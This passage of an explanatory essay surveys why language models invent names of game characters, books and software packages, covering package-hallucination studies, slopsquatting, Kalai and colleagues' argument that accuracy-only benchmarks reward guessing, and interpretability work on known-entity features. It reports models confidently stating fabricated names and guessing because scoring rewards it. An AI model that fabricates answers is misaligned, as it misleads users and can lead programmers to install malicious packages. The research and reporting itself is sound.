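"Drowned Warden" recombines real parts. A model can also slightly misspell a real name, as in "Drowned Kantor", or take a real name from a related work, such as the name of a boss in another game by the same studio. Most of the examples from games and fiction below are reader reports. Each describes one conversation or search, so it shows that an error occurred but not how common it is.

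In *Please*, the economist DeLong describes a chatbot answer that contained several kinds of error. DeLong had asked for the second volume of Elisabeth Wheatley's Daindreth fantasy series. The chatbot listed five books, starting with *Rise of the Sparrows*, a real novel that opens a different series by another author, Sarina Langer. DeLong could not explain the mix-up and doubted that any web page discussed one author and then the other.

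The same list included *Daindreth's Outrider* and *Daindreth's Champion*, neither of which exists. According to DeLong, the real series is *Daindreth's Assassin*, *Outlaw*, *Traitor*, *Sorceress* and *Empress*. The false titles follow the same formula, the hero's name plus a role. "Outrider" also shares its first syllable with "Outlaw", but is too different to be a misspelling. The earlier "Zac Goldwin" similarly shares part of Goldsmith's surname.

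The chatbot's direct answer was *Daindreth's Assassin*, which is a real title, but of the first volume. The chatbot had put the transferred novel first in its list. Checking only whether the answer was a real book in the series would not have caught the error.

In a forum post, *[Funny] ChatGPT's Suggestions for Last Epoch*, a user describes asking an early version of ChatGPT for an example of stopping time in Last Epoch, a game about time travel. ChatGPT described two enemies, a "Time Wraith" that rewinds time to heal itself and a "Time Weaver" that creates damaging rifts. The user searched the web and found no sign of either in the game. Both names seem to combine the game's theme with a word that would suit almost any fantasy monster. A web search is weaker evidence than the game's files would be, but it still counts against the names being real.

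Some invented names are harder to refute because there is no complete list to check them against. In a comment on the games newsletter Game File, a reader describes asking Google's Gemini for a game whose title has four words, all beginning with K. Gemini answered with "King K. Rool's Krazy Kartoon Kapers", supposedly a well-known cancelled game for the Super Nintendo. King K. Rool is a real Nintendo villain, but the title has six words, and one begins with R. Gemini also gave three source links, all broken. The broken links make the title suspect, but they don't settle the matter as a released game's files would, because no registry lists every cancelled game.

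An invented name can also appear beside a real one. *Harry Potter is Still Here!* (2025), a study of models trained to forget the Harry Potter books, includes an example completion in its grading instructions. The completion mentions the real Forbidden Forest, then a hiding place called the "Cursed Mountain". Under the instructions, only the forest counts as a name from the books. Both names pair an ominous adjective with a landscape, so a reader who recognised only the forest might accept the mountain too.

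Transfer is especially easy within a long-running series. Creative Bloq's *Google AI Overview gets Pokémon facts wrong, gamers are infuriated* reports that when a player asked where to find the loaded dice in *Pokémon Sword and Shield*, Google's AI Overview gave directions past the Celadon mansion and department store, which belong to other Pokémon games. An AI Overview draws on web pages as well as a model's memory, so the error may have come from a page about the wrong game.

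A false name can also come from a false source. GamesRadar's *Keep it up, MMO fans* describes how players of *World of Warcraft* and then *Destiny 2* posted excitedly about a nonexistent character called Glorbo. Automatically written articles repeated the name as fact. The systems that wrote them copied a name that people had invented.

The owner of the game-development site Red Blob Games (2025) looked through requests for pages that did not exist on the site and picked out addresses that ChatGPT seemed to have invented. One used the folder name "hex-grids", while the real folder is "hexagons". Others combined an existing folder with a nonexistent page or put a real page in the wrong folder. Some named topics that the owner could plausibly have written about. The owner knows which pages exist, so the addresses are certainly false, but a failed request doesn't show whether a model or a person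 made the mistake.

### Package names, the best-measured case

These examples don't show how often each kind of error occurs. There is better data on software packages, which are reusable code that programmers install by name from a public registry, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A registry lists every package it holds, so a program can check whether thousands of names exist without relying on human judgment.

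False package names are also a security risk. An attacker can register a name that models often invent and upload malicious code under it, a tactic known as slopsquatting. Researchers therefore withhold most of the names they collect.

In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) used 16 models to generate 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. The prompts were questions from the programming site Stack Overflow and tasks based on descriptions of popular packages. They collected package names from installation commands in the output. They also asked each model which packages its code needed, and separately which packages the task needed. Of 2.23 million package mentions, 19.7% were fabricated, and these included 205,474 distinct names.

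On average, 5.2% of package mentions by commercial models were false, compared with 21.7% for open models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%. These rates don't give the chance that a whole program contains a false name.

Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced a false name and ran each one ten more times. The same false name came back in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. A name with a 50% chance of appearing in each run would appear in all ten only about 0.1% of the time, and one with a 90% chance about 35% of the time, so in many cases the model was very likely to produce the false name. The 39% may include names that were unlikely to begin with, since the researchers chose only prompts that had already produced a false name.

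Restricting the models to their more probable tokens did not help either, and the rate of false names rose slightly. The false name can be the most probable one, as in the earlier example where "Warden" outranked "Cantor".

### What edit distance can and cannot show

Researchers often use Levenshtein distance to measure how close fabricated names come to real ones. It is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another. For example, "Kantor" is one edit from "Cantor".

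Spracklen and colleagues compared 76,489 false Python names with the nearest real names. Only 13.4% were one or two edits away, while 37.9% were three to five away and 48.6% were six or more. They concluded that most false names differ substantially from real ones and are not simple misspellings.

That is good evidence against misspelling as the main way names are fabricated, but weaker evidence about recombination. Every false name in the nine-name game consists of two genuine words, yet none is within three edits of a real boss's name. "Drowned Warden" is five edits from "Drowned Cantor", and "Pale Cantor" six from its nearest neighbours. Levenshtein distance counts character edits, so it cannot detect that one whole word has been swapped for another.

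*When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (Zheng, Guan and Liu, 2026) found false names much closer to real ones in Rust, a less widely used programming language whose packages are called crates. The study tested models on 2,794 coding tasks and set aside cases in which a model had mistaken part of an existing library for a separate crate. Of the remaining false mentions, 40.8% were one or two edits from a real crate's name and 86.5% were within five. In about a third of cases, the false name lacked a hyphen that the closest real name had.

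| Edits to the nearest real name | Python, 2024 | Rust, 2026 | False boss names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 13.4% | 40.8% | 0 of 6 |
| 3 to 5 | 37.9% | 45.7% | 4 of 6 |
| 6 or more | 48.6% | 13.5% | 2 of 6 |

The two percentage columns are not directly comparable because Zheng and colleagues counted a name each time it occurred, whereas Spracklen and colleagues appear to have counted each distinct name once. If models repeat near misses more often than fabricated names that are less like real ones, counting every occurrence makes near misses look more common.

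The Rust figures may also include names that were never meant to be crates. Zheng and colleagues treated a name before a double colon as a possible crate, but Rust programmers put data type names there too. Those names usually join words without a hyphen, so some of the missing hyphens may come from valid code. The study is better evidence that models confuse similar names than of exactly how often they misspell them.

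### False packages from the 2026 models

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, reran the 2024 prompts on five newer models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. The November version covers 199,840 generations, with names checked against the live registries. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of package mentions were false, depending on the model. All five rates fall between GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59% and the 2024 commercial average of 5.2%, so none of the newer models improved on the best older one. DeepSeek V3.2, an open-weight model, had a rate of 4.8%, far below the 2024 average for open models.

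The share of generations that contained a false package was lower, at 2.2% to 3.4%. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate per mention but the lowest per generation, partly because it declined or returned no usable code for 31.5% of prompts, and so named no packages in those responses.

These prompts had been public since January 2025, so some may have entered the newer models' training data, which would make the rates look better than they should. The result also doesn't extend to much smaller models. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some with only 1.3 to 1.5 billion parameters, and found that on average 24.7% of the Python packages they named did not exist.

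The programming language and the counting rules also affect the measured rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was 4.8% in Churilov's study but 16.2% in Zheng and colleagues' Rust study. Models may know Rust less well, but Zheng and colleagues also counted misplaced library parts as false crates, and those parts made up nearly half of all errors.

Models invent other software names too. Li and Gao (2025), in *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain*, tested four GPT and Llama models and found nonexistent GitHub accounts and web domains in their output. Most of the plugins the models recommended for automating software builds and tests did not exist. A reference to such a plugin combines an account name with a project name, so a model can get it wrong in much the same way as it gets a two-word boss name wrong. The models also invented more names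 when asked directly for a recommendation than when asked for code.

### Why a near match means little in a crowded registry

The five models in Churilov's study had 104 invented names in common, and 54 of these are one edit from a registered package. An earlier version of the study used a threshold of two edits, but 81 of the 104 names meet it, and Churilov judged it too loose to be informative.

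The number of possible neighbours grows very quickly with edit distance. An eight-character name made from letters, digits and hyphens has about 600 other strings one edit away and well over 100,000 two edits away. npm has about 4.2 million registered names and PyPI about 857,000. Many of them use the same common programming words that a model would use, so an invented name can easily be close to a real one without being a distorted memory of it.

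A match at one edit is stronger evidence of a misspelling, but it can also occur by chance. To estimate how often, we could measure what share of the plausible names people invent from scratch are also within one edit of a registered package. Ignoring chance matches would be like comparing "Drowned Warden" with every game enemy ever released. We would almost certainly find something similar, but we would not learn where the model got the name.

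Crowding also makes it harder to tell whether models carry names over from other programming languages. Spracklen and colleagues found that 8.7% of the false Python names were real JavaScript packages, while eight other registries together accounted for only 0.8%. Models may well carry names over from JavaScript, but its registry, npm, then held about 5.1 million packages, so some matches were probably accidental. Only 133 of the false names, or 0.17%, belonged to packages that had existed and later disappeared from PyPI, so memories of deleted packages explain almost none of the fabrications.

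A crowded registry can lower the measured error rate, because a made-up name may happen to exist. Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), in *Importing Phantoms*, suggest this as one reason why the 11 models they tested did better in JavaScript. On average, 15% of JavaScript prompts produced at least one nonexistent package, compared with 23% for Python and 25% for Rust. At the time, npm had nearly 3.4 million packages, PyPI about 605,000 and the Rust registry about 170,000. Churilov also found lower rates in JavaScript for every model. But in 2024, Spracklen and colleagues had found a higher rate in JavaScript (21.3%) than in Python (15.8%), so registry size cannot be the whole explanation.

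### Names that several models invent

In the 2024 study, 81% of the distinct false names were each produced by only one of the 16 models. This suggests that different models mostly invent different names, even when they belong to the same family and presumably share much of their training data.

Most of the 2,282 distinct false names in Churilov's study came from only one or a few of the five models. The 104 names that all five produced are less than 5% of the total, but they account for about 42% of all false mentions. More than half of those shared mentions are of the 54 names that are one edit away from a registered package.

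Pairs of models overlapped only moderately in the false names they produced. Churilov divided the number of false names that two models shared by the number that either had produced. This ratio averaged 0.22 and was highest, at 0.34, for DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini. Churilov could not determine whether those two had learned from similar data or had developed similar naming patterns independently.

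Churilov proposes two causes for the invented names that all five models share. One is shared training data. If many tutorials refer to a package by an informal name, or by the name of a module inside it, models from different companies can learn the same wrong name. The other is that models extend a naming convention too far. On npm, a prefix such as "@ember/" marks packages that belong to one organisation. The models try to install "@ember/service" as a separate package, but the Ember project supplies that module only inside its main package. Only the organisation can register names under the prefix, so an attacker cannot exploit this error by registering the invented name.

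Neither explanation has been tested directly, although the Rust results offer some support. When models mistook part of an existing library for a separate crate, 55% of the distinct names came from more than one model, compared with 25% for other false names. Different models seem more likely to produce the same name when they confuse something that exists than when they invent freely.

Models also tend to reuse the same names when asked to invent them. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, studied stories written by 20 models and found that a few names, such as Elara and Elias, kept recurring. With ordinary prompts, two characters drawn at random from the same model's stories had the same name 7.3% of the time on average. When the researchers banned the most common names, the models began to overuse others. This shows that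 a model's choices can be far from random even when no correct answer exists. The characters' names are not fabrications in the sense used here, however, because the user asked for something new.

Mozo Quesada and colleagues also cite work that traced one recurring pattern, a character called Elias in a story about a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in an open model's post-training data. Churilov's first explanation needs this kind of evidence. For package names, researchers would have to find the tutorials from which several models learned the same mistake. For a forgotten game, they would have to check whether "Drowned Warden" had appeared in the training data or whether each model had put it together from the same familiar words.

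## Why guessing produces false names at a predictable rate

A language model can learn false names from errors in its training data, but it would still produce false names even if all that data were accurate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) derives a minimum error rate for pretrained models and argues that the errors survive later training because the usual tests reward guessing. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in Nature, revises the argument and adds an experiment.

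### From recognising a name to producing one

The argument links generating an answer to a simpler task called Is-It-Valid, in which a classifier labels each candidate answer as valid or an error. Half of the candidates are valid answers drawn from the same distribution as the training text, and the rest are errors drawn uniformly from all plausible errors.

A language model can serve as this classifier because it assigns a probability to every possible answer. If there are |E| plausible errors, the classifier accepts an answer when the model's probability of generating it is above 1/|E| and rejects it otherwise. This is a different test from asking the model whether the answer is right.

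The bound for a single fixed prompt is:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that the model generates an error.
- err_iiv is the share of candidates that the classifier labels wrongly.
- |V| is the number of valid answers.
- δ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the accepted answers and the total that the training distribution gives to them.

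The bound holds for any model if the set of plausible answers is finite and the training distribution contains no errors. With many prompts, the fraction becomes the largest number of valid answers to any prompt divided by the smallest number of errors for any prompt. This version also assumes that the training data consist of exemplary dialogues with the same mix of prompts that users send. Kalai and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic but expect even higher error rates when it fails.

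Suppose 20 first words and 20 second words suit the name of a boss in a dark fantasy game. They combine into 400 names, of which three are real and 397 are false. A model that has learned only the genre gives each name a probability of 1/400. That is below the threshold of 1/397, so the classifier rejects every name, including the three real ones, and mislabels half of the candidates. Because it accepts nothing, δ is 0. The bound gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 3/397, or 99.24%, and the model's actual error rate is 397/400, or 99.25%.

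The lower bound on the error rate is looser when there are few false names. With the nine combinations of the game's own six words, a model that guesses uniformly is wrong 67% of the time, but the bound guarantees only an error rate of at least 50%.

The proof divides the answers at the threshold. Above it, each wrong answer that the classifier accepts adds 1/(2|E|) to the classification error. The model generates that answer with probability more than 1/|E|, so the answer adds at least twice as much to the generation error.

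Below the threshold, the classifier's mistakes are the valid answers it rejects. The training distribution gives these answers a total probability equal to twice their share of the classification error. The model's total probability for all answers below the threshold is within δ of this amount. The model gives each valid answer there a probability of at most 1/|E|, and there are at most |V| of them, so their total is at most |V|/|E|. The rest of the model's probability below the threshold must fall on errors. Adding this to the error probability above the threshold gives the bound.

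### A model can fabricate often and still classify well

Poor classification implies poor generation, but a model can generate poorly and still classify well. Suppose that, with the same 400 names, a model answers "Drowned Warden" half the time and otherwise picks one of the three real bosses at random. It fabricates a name in 50% of its answers. Yet the classifier accepts all three real names and rejects 396 of the 397 false ones, so its error rate is only about 0.13%. Both distributions put all their probability on accepted names, so δ is 0. The bound is then below zero, so it doesn't constrain this model's fabrication rate.

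The Is-It-Valid test draws its errors uniformly, so it rarely includes the one false name that the model produces most often, even though that name appears in half of the model's own answers. Real models also seem to repeat particular false names, since many of the false package names in the 2024 study appeared in all ten repeated runs. A high rate of fabrication therefore doesn't prove that a model can't tell real names from false ones, and a model that scores well on random false names may still miss the ones it generates.

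The bound is also weaker when δ is large. Kalai and colleagues expect δ to be small after pretraining because it equals the slope of the training loss as the probabilities of all the accepted answers are scaled up or down together. If the slope weren't zero, scaling them in one direction would reduce the loss, and training should already have made that change. Their paper reprints OpenAI's results for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

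This is why they describe hallucination as inevitable only for pretrained models. A program that answered from a fixed database and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would make no errors, but it would be badly calibrated as a model of ordinary text.

However, Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that under certain assumptions a model that gives any probability to statements outside its training data will almost certainly hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. They assume that true statements are rare among the possible ones, and that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. A model that spreads its probability over many unseen statements therefore puts most of it on false ones, and if it concentrates on a single statement instead, that statement is probably false.

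If a model has seen only "Ashen Warden" among the 400 names, the result implies that, on average, at least 99.2% of the probability it gives to other names should fall on false ones. This figure depends heavily on the assumption that all unseen names are equally likely, which fits names in fiction poorly.

### Facts that appear only once

Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala had already linked the error rate to rare facts in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), but their model of training didn't include prompts or abstention. The 2025 paper derives a version that includes both. It considers facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the answers to other questions, and "I don't know" is also a valid response.

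The once-seen rate, written sr, is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples. It estimates the chance that the next example will answer a question the data doesn't cover. If 200 of 1,000 examples give the birthday of someone whose birthday appears nowhere else, the chance that the next example concerns a new person is roughly 20%. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate, after I. J. Good and Alan Turing.

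A calibrated model still has to give dates for unseen people about as often as the training distribution does. Because it has no information about those dates, it will be right about once in 365 attempts. Answers missing from the training data cannot have influenced the model, so the proof treats them as if they were chosen after training. Any classifier is wrong about answers chosen this way half the time on average.

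With N training examples, the result holds with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. With a once-seen rate of 20% and perfect calibration, the minimum error rate is 18.0% for 100 million examples and 7.7% for 1 million. For 10,000 examples, the formula gives a negative number. The usual summary, that a once-seen rate of 20% means at least 20% errors, therefore applies only to very large data sets.

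Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated algorithm that nearly reaches the floor. With 100 million examples, its error rate would be at most 20.1%. It memorises every birthday it sees, even once, and guesses only about people it hasn't seen. It therefore gets the people seen once right, and their number only indicates how many others are missing. A real network often fails to learn a fact from one exposure, as the studies of rare facts showed, so its error rate should be above the floor.

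### How far the result applies to fiction

The once-seen rate describes a large pool of questions, such as the name of the final boss in each of many thousands of obscure games. If 30% of the relevant training examples answered a question that no other example answered, a calibrated pretrained model should get roughly 30% of such questions wrong, once the pool is large enough. That figure doesn't give the chance of an error for any particular game.

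Games also differ greatly in coverage. A popular game's bosses appear in walkthroughs, reviews and wikis, so their once-seen rate and the floor are both close to zero, while bosses from a forgotten game may appear on one page or none. Kalai and colleagues don't estimate the rate for game characters, so the theorem gives no number for "Drowned Warden".

Errors can be common even when the floor is near zero. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this for references to books and articles. Most publications are mentioned in several places, such as journals, personal web pages and other papers' references, so few should appear only once in the training data. Models have nonetheless often fabricated references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the network stores titles less reliably than a database built from the same training data would. A model could likewise recall a boss's name badly even if the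 boss appears on dozens of pages.

The classification bound covers this case in principle. If no setting of a network's weights can classify answers well, the network must also generate errors. The paper's example is a trigram model, which chooses each word based on the previous two. Its choice between "out of her mind" and "out of his mind" can't depend on whether the sentence began with "She" or "He", so it is wrong at least half the time when both are equally common. There is no simple way to find the equivalent error rate for a modern network asked about characters' names.

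Naming patterns break the assumption that facts are arbitrary. Kalai and Vempala saw no statistical reason for models to hallucinate about systematic facts, meaning those that follow a rule. A boss's name is partly systematic. Suppose a model has learned "Ashen Warden", the four words that make up the game's other two boss names, and the fact that no word occurs in two names. Only four combinations remain, and two are real, so a random guess is right half the time. Without the pattern, the model would choose among 399 unseen names and be right about 0.5% of the time.

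The pattern makes a correct guess much more likely, but it also makes wrong guesses look right. In a similar case, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots in November 2025 what the abbreviation "PGGB" stands for, and none of them searched the web. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy", which are both wrong but fit the four letters. Claude named an investment fund whose initials don't match.

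Das and Srivastava note that their results, like the earlier ones, can tolerate some departure from equal likelihood, though the bound becomes weaker. In a small experiment where the assumptions probably fail, they trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews and generated new text. The share of outputs that weren't in the training data closely tracked the share that human and AI judges said could not be reviews. But whether a text could be a review is a much looser standard than whether a name exists, so the experiment is weak evidence about characters or packages.

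Missing or once-seen facts also can't explain every error. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave models a description and asked which of two similar scientists it matched. One fact in the description ruled out one of the scientists. When the models answered with only a name, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% across eight configurations of models from four companies. Many errors remained even when the model had correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts.

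Hu and colleagues attribute these errors to common associations overriding rarer ones. In one example, the model is given a description of a physicist who did not formulate special relativity, but it still chooses Einstein over Fermi. Both candidates are real people, so the test doesn't measure fabricated names. But it suggests that a model could name a boss from a famous game instead of one from an obscure game, even when it has learned both. This is consistent with the once-seen result, which is only a lower limit.

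### Why a test-taker should guess

Post-training could in principle teach a model to abstain whenever it would otherwise guess, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests used to compare models reward guessing. Most of these tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing is always the best strategy, however small p is.

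A penalty for errors changes this. If a wrong answer costs L points, the expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × L

The expected score for guessing is positive only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). In the earlier example, a model with weak recall gave "Cantor" a 38% probability as the word after "Drowned", and one with strong recall gave it 91%. If those figures are the true chances of being right, guessing has the following expected scores, while abstaining always scores 0.

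| Penalty for an error | Confidence needed to answer | Score at 38% | Score at 91% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Above 0% | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| 1 | Above 50% | −0.24 | 0.82 |
| 3 | Above 75% | −1.48 | 0.64 |
| 9 | Above 90% | −5.20 | 0.10 |

The model with weak recall should answer only under the scoring rule in the first row, and Kalai and colleagues found that most influential tests use that rule. Nine of the ten tests they reviewed give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, is scored on a ten-point scale, but under its instructions an honest "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair answer containing some hallucinations.

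Which of two OpenAI models ranks higher on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, depends on the scoring rule. When Kalai and colleagues ran both, the older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, while GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly and declined the rest. By accuracy alone, o4-mini is better. If each wrong answer subtracted one point, o4-mini would score −56 out of 100 and GPT-5-mini would score −5.

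When told to make its best guess, GPT-5-mini almost stopped declining to answer. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2% under the same instruction, but its error rate rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. About 62% of all questions went from declined to answered, yet accuracy rose by less than 6 percentage points. The model was evidently right on only about one in eleven of the questions it had been declining, so most of its abstentions had prevented a false answer.

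This evidence shows that the usual scoring favours guessing. It is harder to determine how much of a model's guessing results from that scoring, because developers also train on human preferences and on tests of their own. To measure this effect, someone would have to train otherwise identical models under different scoring rules.

### Stating the penalty in the question

As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose an "open rubric", a statement in each question of how the answer will be scored. For example, a question might come with the instruction that abstaining earns 75% of the credit for a correct answer, so the model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. They want popular existing tests to adopt this, since a separate hallucination test would have little influence if the main leaderboards continued to reward guessing.

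They tried it on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. With ordinary scoring, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. Accuracy fell from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 49% to 36% for Grok 4.

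When the prompt stated a penalty of one point per error, the safeguard improved all four scores. Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 0.46 to 0.55 and GPT-5's from 0.18 to 0.30. Stating the penalty also helped without the safeguard. Under the same one-point penalty, Grok 4 scored 0.02 when the prompt didn't mention the penalty and 0.22 when it did.

The safeguard also improved scores when the rubric set no penalty for errors, but there the instructions ruled out abstention, so the model chose the better of its two answers instead. None of the models adjusted fully to high penalties. Without the safeguard, all four had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9 points, so they would have done better by never answering. Because the experiment changed the prompts rather than the training, it leaves open whether developers who adopted open rubrics would produce models that fabricate less.

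Kalai and colleagues themselves raise the objection that users rarely state a confidence threshold. Someone who asks for a boss's name won't add that a wrong answer loses three points. A model could follow stated rules perfectly and still guess in ordinary conversation, so developers would also have to decide what penalty it should assume by default. The right penalty depends on the use, since a false boss's name might spoil a quiz, while a false package name could lead a programmer to install malicious code.

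Sorting answers into correct, wrong and abstained also leaves no category for hedged answers. "I think it's Drowned Warden, but I'm not sure" is less misleading than the bare name, though a strict marker would call both wrong. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this limit too and suggest extending tests to cover expressions of partial confidence.

Better recall or web search won't remove the problem, because some questions have no available answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, makes this point but adds that hallucinations are still avoidable, because a model can decline to answer. If a model searches for a forgotten game and finds nothing, scoring by accuracy still rewards it for guessing.

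### Accuracy and restraint in late 2026

Some tests now penalise errors. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from October 2026, tests factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. The benchmark defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined or answered only partly. The net score, which ranges from −100 to 100, subtracts wrong answers from correct ones.

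Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, but Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score. The table shows why. The other figures are approximate and derived from the published scores.

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | 5% | 22% |
| Declined or partly correct | 37% | 10% |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | 69% |
| Net score | 54 | 46 |

Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly, but when it fails to give the right answer, it usually gives a wrong one. In the same situation, Gemini 4 Carbon usually declines or gives a partial answer. The two rates cover different questions because the models don't fail on the same ones, but that could hardly explain such a large gap.

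Newer models don't always guess less. On the previous version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 was more accurate than Fable 5 (67.2% against 65.4%) but had a higher hallucination rate (72.6% against 63.6%), which left the net score level. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* also reports that Opus 5 scored 7 points higher than Opus 4.8, although its hallucination rate rose 14 points to 50%.

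By contrast, the hallucination rate of Google's models fell. In November 2025, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, Gemini 3 Pro led the original test with 53% accuracy and a net score of 13, despite a hallucination rate of 88%. Only four of the 40 models tested scored above zero. On version 1.1, Gemini 4 Argon has a rate of 4%, the lowest of any model listed. The new version drops questions that had become too easy, but models would mostly have answered those correctly, and correct answers don't count towards this rate. The fall is strong evidence that a developer can greatly reduce guessing within a year, though the scores don't show how Google did it.

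A model that knows very little can also have a low rate. On the older version, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for a small model called MiniCPM5-1B. A program that declined every question would have a rate of 0% and a net score of 0.

None of the benchmark's six broad subject areas is devoted to games or novels, so these percentages don't transfer directly to characters' names. But a model probably can't correctly answer a question about a forgotten game, and how often it guesses in that situation matters more to the person asking than how many answers it knows overall.

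## How a model decides whether it knows a name

To decline only the questions it can't answer, a model needs an internal signal that distinguishes them from the rest. Researchers have found such signals for names, and these respond to the name in the question, before the model starts its answer. When a user asks for the name of a boss in a game, the name in the question is the game's title, so the signal concerns the game and not the boss.

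### Features for known and unknown names

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that makes a token's representation easier to interpret by rewriting it as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of thousands. Each feature has a fixed direction, which is the pattern of numbers it contributes, and a strength that varies by token and is zero for most of them.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for features that distinguish known from unknown names in Google's Gemma 2 models. They tested basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They discarded the names in between and scored each feature:

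separation = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

Reversing the subtraction gave the score for unknown-name features. The best features of both kinds were in the middle layers and worked for all four types of name. The top known-name feature responds to *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine", while the top unknown-name feature responds to "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". Like "Drowned Warden", these false titles are real names with part changed.

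The features track what the model can recall, not what exists. A real but obscure player is an unknown name by this definition. The unknown-name features also responded more often to 283 song titles released after the models' training data ended.

To test whether the features affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues used steering, which adds a feature's direction d to a representation x during processing:

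x_new = x + αd

The chat version of Gemma 2 2B was asked 100 questions about unknown names, some of which it normally declined. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made it decline nearly all of them, and preventing the network from writing in that feature's direction made it decline far fewer. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but in one case it made the model invent facts about a nonexistent player called Wilson Brown, whom it had otherwise declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

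The researchers found these features in the base model, before post-training, yet the features changed how often the chat version declined to answer. This suggests that the model learned to distinguish known names from unknown ones during pretraining, and that post-training taught it to use that distinction when deciding whether to decline.

The features may also affect recall. The attention heads that extract facts about a subject attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Strengthening the unknown-name feature reduced this attention even when the name was known.

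### A familiar game with a forgotten boss

Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, seems to decline to answer by default. A group of "can't answer" features is active whenever a user asks a question. Features for familiar names and known answers suppress this group, which allows the model to reply. When a name is unfamiliar, little suppresses the group, features for unfamiliar names strengthen it, and the model declines.

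This arrangement can fail because a familiar name may stop the model from declining to answer even if it can't recall the requested detail. When asked for a paper by the prominent AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous paper that he did not write. When asked the same about a less well-known researcher, it said it could not confidently name one. Some of the familiar-name features were weakly active in the Karpathy case, and strongly inhibiting them made the model decline there too. The paper it named is real, but the same failure could produce a fabricated name.

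Suppose the made-up game were famous. The model recalls its setting, its studio and Ashen Warden, but not the boss of an optional dungeon. When a user asks for that boss, the familiar title suppresses abstention, and the model has to produce a name from weak recall. "Drowned Warden" is a likely result. If the game were obscure, the title would be unfamiliar, and a model that abstains by default would be more likely to do so. Greater familiarity with a game could therefore make a false name more likely for its minor characters.

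This is a prediction, since the experiments on these features didn't use game characters. Researchers could test it by separately varying how well known the game and the boss are.

Asking the model whether it knows a name is not a reliable substitute for the internal signal. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B yes-or-no questions of the form "Are you sure you know the movie X?" The model leaned towards "Yes" even for unknown names, although its internal features separated known from unknown names well. Steering with the known-name feature made it lean slightly further towards "Yes".

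### Does the model rely on these features?

Steering shows what a feature can do when researchers push it hard, but the feature may act differently in ordinary use. Ferrando and colleagues used pushes about twice the size of the whole representation, and the interventions on Claude 3.5 Haiku were also much stronger than the features' normal activity. In Claude, strengthening the unfamiliar-name features alone did not make the model decline a question about Michael Jordan.

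Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested the Gemma features at strengths that occur naturally. They paired a question about an unknown name with a similar one about a known name, copied the feature's value from the first question into the second, and measured how much abstention came with it:

share transferred = rise in abstention after copying ÷ natural difference in abstention

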